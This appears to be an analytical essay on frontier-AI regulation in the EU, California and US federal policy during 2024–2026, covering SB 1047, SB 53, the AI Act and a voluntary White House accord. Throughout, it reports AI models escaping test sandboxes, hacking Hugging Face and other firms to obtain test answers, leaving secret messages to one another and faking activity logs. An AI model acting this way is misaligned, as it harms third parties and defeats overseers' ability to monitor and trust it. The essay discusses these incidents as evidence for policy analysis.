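The panel's experts contributed to the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, say whether any of these breaches had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The first question is probably the most useful, because a complete list would show whether the publicly disclosed incidents were rare accidents or part of a pattern. Uuk adds that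 the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

If the answers are inadequate, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, as well as its source code. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. It can send in outside experts, but must consider any ties they have to developers, including contracts within the previous 12 months.

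The Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. In an emergency, it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission could therefore act much faster to stop a dangerous release than to punish a past mistake.

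On paper, the EU's enforcement powers go well beyond anything in Britain, but the weak point is staffing. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and the office is still building up the technical knowledge needed for enforcement. Britain's AISI has more than twice as many specialists but no law on frontier AI to enforce, so neither body yet has both the powers and the expertise that Narayan praised in the factory inspectors.

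European politicians disagree about how well the system is working. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports Virkkunen's view that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI. Uuk also cites a *New York Times* account that fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation. These complaints are compatible with Virkkunen's claim, since adequate rules can still be poorly enforced.

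### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised an unresolved legal question that partly determines whether the rules are adequate. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can penalise them.

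The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the developer tested it. A company could still argue that a specific exemption for testing should prevail over a general duty about risk, and that legislators wanted to leave laboratories free to experiment.

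OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The company could therefore contest a penalty for what it did before August, but the timing would not excuse a poor answer to a request that the Commission sent afterwards.

This gap is a better argument that the Act came too early than any objection to its FLOP threshold. Legislators mostly imagined harm from released products and gave less thought to models that could do harm while their developers were still studying them. But waiting until 2026 to legislate would have left the Commission with no duty to interpret and no power to ask what had happened. Narrowing one exemption would be easier than writing the whole chapter from scratch.

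In November, three groups working on AI policy, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the frontier rules in full. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, and two members of the European Parliament joined them. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Uuk summarises the letter in a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk.

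The point about self-declaration is sound, and it applies to the threshold as much as to the Code, because the Commission learns that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP mainly from its developer. The letter's signatories are less careful about the incidents. They state that AI systems attacked European IT systems, but the Commission was still asking the companies whether the incidents had affected the EU. Going straight to the heaviest penalties before the companies answered would have left the Commission with a weak case in court.

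The Commission had taken no formal action by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that it was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In its first four months with enforcement powers, the Commission had obliged two of the world's leading developers to answer questions that their voluntary documents had left open, but it had not yet shown that it would order a developer to change anything.

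## California: disclosure first, and a developer that later asked for more

In August 2024, four weeks after the EU's AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set safety duties for frontier developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that figure.

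### Two bills, clause by clause

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against sophisticated attackers, write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that outsiders had downloaded. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

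SB 53 contains no such ban. Its enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. The law sets no standard for what the framework must achieve, but the developer must follow it, and the state can fine a developer that does not.

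| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tune one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
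| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Before release | Test the model, take reasonable care over safeguards, and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model; large developers must summarise their risk assessments |
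| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though the framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
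| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency, by regulation, every year from 2027 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

For a model with a $500 million computing bill, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. These penalties would have required actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, though the Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to comply. Under SB 53, a single fine is always less than 0.2% of the company's revenue for the previous year. The act still requires frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report incidents and publish basic information,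 but it sets no penalty if they don't, so it barely binds a well-funded newcomer with few customers.

### A veto that asked for evidence

Before the veto, eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and said that any Californian law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also objected that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous. And he criticised the bill for applying strict standards to large models even when people used them for the most basic functions.

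Yet Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, focuses on even richer companies and also ignores how people use a model. His objections to scope therefore can't explain why he accepted one bill and rejected the other, but the weight of the duties can. If the threshold covers the wrong company, a disclosure law makes that company do some paperwork, while a ban on release could keep it from releasing a product. In Collingridge's terms, SB 53 had the lower control cost.

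Newsom's request for evidence is harder to reconcile with the veto. Much of the evidence about frontier models was in the developers' files, and SB 1047 would have made them disclose some of it through audits and incident reports. Newsom could have asked the legislature to keep those clauses and drop the ban on risky releases. He vetoed the whole bill, and California had no frontier law in force for another fifteen months.

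### What survived from the expert report

Newsom asked a group of academics to supply the missing analysis. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. Under its "trust but verify" approach, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the developers say. The report did not endorse any particular bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledged.

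Wiener used the report anyway. On 9 July he announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest companies, in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An analysis by the California Assembly lists further changes based on the report. Developers would have to say which dangerous capabilities they tested for, at what level they would act, and whether they could still shut a model down. The final act refers to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and describes incident reports as a way for the state to monitor AI's effects after release. Similar reasoning led economists to value provisional rules.

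Less of the "verify" half of the formula survived. SB 1047 required audits from 2026. An earlier draft of SB 53, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), postponed them to 2030, and the final act doesn't require them. The shutdown clause was a requirement in SB 1047, became a disclosure in the July amendments, and is absent from the final text. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The act also gives no agency a right to examine a model, so California has little means of checking what developers disclose.

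Employees might have filled part of that gap, but late amendments narrowed the act's whistleblower protection to employees responsible for dealing with critical risks. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the act protects far fewer people than its supporters suggest. An engineer who maintains the computers and notices a model evading its controls may not be protected. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report a breach of the law, but it is little help to those who report something legal.

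Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 call for published frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This support is notable because AEI is a free-market think tank, and its own Will Rinehart had argued against earlier state bills.

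### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the state learned in 2026. Frameworks and model reports are public, but incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of risks from models in internal use that large developers normally send every three months. The Office of Emergency Services begins publishing anonymised totals only in 2027. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

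The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had promised in its framework that any model with a high cybersecurity risk would have special safeguards to stop it deceiving people or sabotaging research. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, and the Midas Project said the safeguards appeared to be missing. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

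Whoever was right, the dispute shows a weakness in making companies obey rules they have written themselves. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. The law does not let any official reject a framework for being unclear.

A harder test came in the summer. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They had apparently inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced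 it to its own experiment.

On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state learned of the incident because the companies chose to publish it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which did not trigger the law either.

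One clause that might have applied requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. In late August, after the state had given its opinion, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could still dispute that the deception made a catastrophe more likely, but whether the clause applied was less clear than the official's answer implied.

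Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right that it would have had to be reported. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because its ban on unreasonable risks made an exception for "reasonable evaluation", much like the research exemption that troubles lawyers in the EU. Its security duties, however, did apply during testing.

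The bill would also have produced a better investigation. It would have given auditors a right to whatever unredacted material they needed. METR and Redwood could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack. He had been building an AI accountability programme since at least February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In January his office had quickly sent the developer xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images of people who had not consented. Prosecutors already knew how to handle harm to identifiable people, but not a model loose in another company's servers. By early September Wiener, who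 wrote the country's first frontier law, was again seeking voluntary action. He joined legislators from New York and Illinois to ask the leading companies for a safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still regards SB 53 as a critical first step, but recommends that California make sure it hears about enough serious incidents and build up independent assessment. Several people who worked on the 2025 report also contributed to this one, so its approval of their approach is unsurprising, and the gaps it identifies are more informative. The main argument for a disclosure law is that it supplies evidence, but in its first year SB 53 did not require a report of the most instructive incident so far.

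### Anthropic's timetable

Anthropic, one of the developers, defended this sequence of disclosure first and stricter rules later. It supported SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, and in June 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why it had not wanted more. He writes that by 2023 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then, he argues, could easily have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers.

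Amodei supports this with his company's own experience. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy set requirements for models that did not yet exist. He says that with a fixed list like that, unimportant requirements will probably take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks will be missing from the list. A law is also harder to rewrite than a company policy. His account is useful because few people have tried to write such rules and then had to follow them. However, he has a stake in how AI companies are regulated, and the 95% is an illustration, not a measurement.

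He says this is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Yet the final bill was less rigid than one would expect from his argument. It required "reasonable care", let each developer write its own tests, and required a state agency to keep the compute threshold up to date. The drawback was that, with no settled practice to compare against, a developer could not know what a court would consider reasonable until after something had gone wrong.

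By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were definite enough for binding rules, chiefly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how capable frontier models were at hacking. He took as his model the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Anthropic's proposal would work as follows:

- Any model above a compute threshold must undergo testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
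- A government agency can do the testing, or it can license and inspect private testers.
- If the results show an unacceptable risk, the government can block the model's release or reverse it. This power covers only the four risks, and the law must guard against political favouritism.
- Developers must protect their models against theft, test their own defences, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

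The third item, a power to block releases, goes beyond SB 1047, which left the release decision to the developer unless the Attorney General went to court. It also depends on AI testing, which is a weak science, whereas aviation regulators can draw on decades of crashes and flight records. The power is still useful when a test reveals an obvious danger.

Amodei would regulate medicines and other products that AI helps to create much more lightly than frontier developers. For these products, he worries more that regulators will be too slow than that they will miss a risk.

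### From testing to speed limits

The June proposal was out of date within weeks, because it concentrated on the moment of release and the models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind about speed: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. He also feared that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

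He now wanted developers to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees, who would check its safety practices during training as well as before release. Bank supervisors sometimes work on banks' premises in a similar way. He hoped that companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and that governments would seek an understanding with China.

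Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling advanced ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is consistent with the economics of delay, but it concerns when to slow development and is no reason to postpone audits or incident reports, which could have started while the models were still simple.

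The next essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared in November and outlined a law with five principles:

1. requirements to assess risk
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier as a whole.

The outline includes a legal waiting period before a model may help to improve its successor. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. The rule resembles a simple version of the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied, with the regulator adjusting the length of the wait. Two weeks would allow some extra testing, but it is less than a tenth of the five-month doubling time that AISI measured for cyber tasks. It is also one day shorter than SB 53's deadline for reporting most incidents, so the state might learn of a problem only after the wait had ended.

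People who want development to stop consider steps like these far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a full pause, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for a slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. On 7 December, Californian legislators proposed new measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a close reading of two of the bills, describes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27 would go much further. It would limit the computing power that developers devote to AI research, require them to spend a minimum amount on safety, and make them wait before using new models in that research. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

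Other critics suspect that leading developers want to protect their position. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve the companies it covers. OpenAI faced the same suspicion in August, when it asked California to require developers to monitor models during development and strengthen security. A year earlier, it had lobbied against SB 53, warning that young companies often could not afford to comply. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established developers, though he added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

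This applies to some measures in Anthropic's plan more than others. Compulsory testing costs a small developer proportionately more, as in the EU. A speed limit mainly restrains whoever is in front, which gives rivals a chance to catch up, unless everyone slows down together. Amodei wants everyone to do so, and says a coordinated strategy would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may be the only arrangement the leading companies would accept, but it would also tend to preserve their lead.

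### A trigger recognised afterwards

Amodei's account could describe a well-run monitoring stance of collecting evidence, waiting until the risk is clear, and then regulating. Whether it does depends partly on whether anyone had said beforehand what would count as clear. A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that starts a review, a duty or the use of a power. By Amodei's account, Anthropic planned to support precise legislation "when and if risks become more definite". That plan specified no capability, kind of incident or date, and was about as vague as the British government's wish for understanding to have "matured". Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack persuaded Amodei, but he recognised them as his trigger only after they had happened.

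He could reasonably argue that if Anthropic had named a trigger in 2023, it might have named the wrong one, just as its safety policy contained the wrong requirements. Few people would have listed a swarm of agents breaking into another company to cheat on a test. But a trigger doesn't have to describe the exact danger. A law could require a review after any incident in which a model enters an outsider's computers, whatever the reason. It could also set a date for the review, as the early draft of SB 53 did for its audits.

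Voluntary triggers have a poor record in any case. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which grades the leading developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. The companies relaxed these conditions as their models came closer to meeting them. In June Amodei also predicted that AI might one day need controls closer to those on nuclear material, but again he didn't say how anyone would know when they were needed.

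Recognising a trigger late leaves less time to make law. In June, Amodei worried that the policies then under way were at least a year behind the technology. Most Californian bills take effect the January after the governor signs them. A bill introduced in December 2026 and passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, sixteen months after the essay in which he gave the world six to twelve months.

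## The US federal government: voluntary commitments and the events of 2026

States such as California wrote frontier laws partly because Congress had not. Most leading developers are American, so one federal law could reach nearly all of them without the jurisdictional problem that limits Britain. Yet two administrations with very different views of AI have relied mainly on voluntary commitments. The federal government placed one binding duty on frontier developers in 2023 but repealed it within fifteen months.

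### A duty that one signature could end

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made safety pledges to President Biden's White House. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that the pledges were non-binding and covered only future models better than those already available. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as steps that companies could take immediately while officials worked on regulation.

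Biden issued the regulation on 30 October, in Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make developers report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model and how it had performed in safety tests. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists the order among existing requirements to share information before training. California later used the same threshold.

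The order worked much like a disclosure law, except that developers reported to officials instead of the public. It was also very easy to reverse, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Easy reversal helps when a rule proves to be a mistake, but it also lets a new president drop a rule before anyone has found out whether it is one.

The new administration also turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. The government could still test models, but only if developers agreed.

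### Barring state rules without a federal one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the clause. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Under the order, states whose laws the Commerce Department considered too onerous could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

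The complaint behind these measures is reasonable. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". But he would replace the state laws with a single federal statute, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed them and put nothing in their place.

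That is different from being prepared to act, which takes both evidence and powers. The moratorium would have reduced both by blocking state reporting duties and state safety rules. Without the information from those reports, waiting loses much of its option value. A ten-year bar is also a large commitment for people who think the technology changes too fast for lasting rules. Congress could have repealed it early, but only by passing another law.

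OpenAI proposed a different order in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would first write California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws into federal law and then bar the states from adding their own. Developers would then still have federal duties when the state ones ended. The plan would also strengthen CAISI as the government's main tester of frontier models. It appeared in the same week as the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

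### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not make it generally available. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to selected companies that maintain widely used software so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar models.

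This was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic took it voluntarily. No federal frontier law required the company to tell the government about the model, delay it or limit who could use it, so another developer with the same model could have sold it to everyone.

The government took about two months to respond. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he had concerns about it, then signed an order less than two weeks later. Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026, asks developers to submit unreleased frontier models to the government, which has up to 30 days to assess their capabilities and risks. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that this closely resembles the duty Trump had revoked more than sixteen months earlier,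 except that it is voluntary.

Accounts differ on when the 30 days fall. PPC Land puts them before public release, while the Federation of American Scientists puts them before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. The difference would matter for a model like Mythos Preview, which went to partners without a public release. On either reading, a developer can refuse the review without penalty and use the model internally before the review begins.

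The order also forbids mandatory licensing of AI development and caps the review at 30 days to avoid slowing innovation. It therefore restricts the government more firmly than it restricts developers. A later order could lift these limits and Congress could ignore them, but a government that wanted to keep its options open had no obvious reason to rule out licensing in advance.

The official reasons explain this better than worry about immature science does. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them", and that the aim is to have the best and safest technology deployed rapidly. Better evidence about risk would not settle the matter, just as it would not settle Britain's worries about growth.

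### What the models did, and who found out

The June order dealt with models nearly ready for release, but the most alarming events of the summer happened during tests, starting when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September.

Anthropic (2026) explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, while a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up but also judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four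 cases, which exclude the separate incident in the British government's tests.

Meta and Google made similar admissions, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In September, Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported that OpenAI agents had also targeted the federal government, accessing data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and trying to hack the Education Department's website.

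| Developer | What its models did | How the incident came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack in July, and OpenAI traced it to its own test days later |
| Anthropic | Entered outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | Entered another company's systems | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September |
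| OpenAI | Accessed data at two federal agencies and tried to hack a third | OpenAI said in September that its models might have gone after government websites |

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies whose models caused them. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing them, since no federal frontier law required them to, but relying on voluntary disclosure also means that nobody outside the companies can say how complete the list is. The European Commission later tried to find out by demanding information on every breach of containment.

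Some of the most useful evidence existed before the first attack. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, according to emails the newspaper had seen, the executives pressed for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. The 2023 reporting duty covered safety results, so it might have let officials see such tests earlier. It probably would not have given them the internal warnings, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers as well as to require reports.

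OpenAI learned from the events of the summer. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when another internal model exploited a network mistake in September and gained limited internet access, the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. But about two months after the Hugging Face attack, the network still contained a mistake that a model could exploit.

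By then, voters were raising the subject with politicians. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where residents asked their member of Congress about self-improving machines taking over the world. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state frontier AI safety laws called the incidents a "warning shot".

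### One accord with two names

The White House replied on 29 September with the voluntary accord. Mascellino and Basu call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as do Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Press accounts describe the same date, White House meeting, six companies and four promises under both names, so they almost certainly refer to one document.

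Some of the confusion comes from an executive order that Trump signed the same day, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order is separate from the accord, and Compton (2026) treats it as separate in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order changes official vocabulary and places no safety duty on developers.

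Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is best known for making AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made pledges in 2023, were not among the signatories. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and that stop them from hacking other systems
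2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Mascellino adds that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and that the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord gives no date or condition for doing so. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

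The first layer addresses what went wrong in the summer, and it covers training as well as release, which the June order did not. But none of the four layers includes a report to the government, so a board could keep an alarming audit to itself. For a government that says it is monitoring the field, this is a larger defect than the lack of fines.

US law already requires a similar structure for the accounts of listed companies, which must have internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. But a regulator also inspects those auditors, published standards define correct accounts, and executives who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. The accord includes the committees but none of these supports. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, warns that credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid the agencies that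 rated their securities and many shaky securities received top grades. If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors would also be tempted to give favorable assessments.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The best argument for his view is probably speed. Six companies agreed in one afternoon to outside audits, which SB 53 does not require, and they can revise their methods without waiting for a legislature.

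Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A developer could therefore decide which risks its auditor examines and how much of its computer network the auditor sees. OpenAI had already narrowed the investigation of the Hugging Face attack in this way. Lina Khan went further, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

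Wheeler has the stronger argument, because the advantages Londono describes do not depend on the accord being voluntary. A law could require an outside audit, let developers and auditors keep improving the methods, and require that CAISI receive the results. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

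The accord may still have some unintended legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that announced audits and never held them would be an obvious target. But Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. A promise of good controls, like some of the frameworks under SB 53, is also so vague that it is hard to break.

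Those present disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as a success already, according to Basu. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House AI task force. If proposals go out of date before Congress votes on them, waiting for the technology to settle is unlikely to produce a law. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability, and more than three years of that decade have passed.

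### Power without settled rules

A government can act forcefully against a frontier developer even if it has passed no law on frontier AI. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

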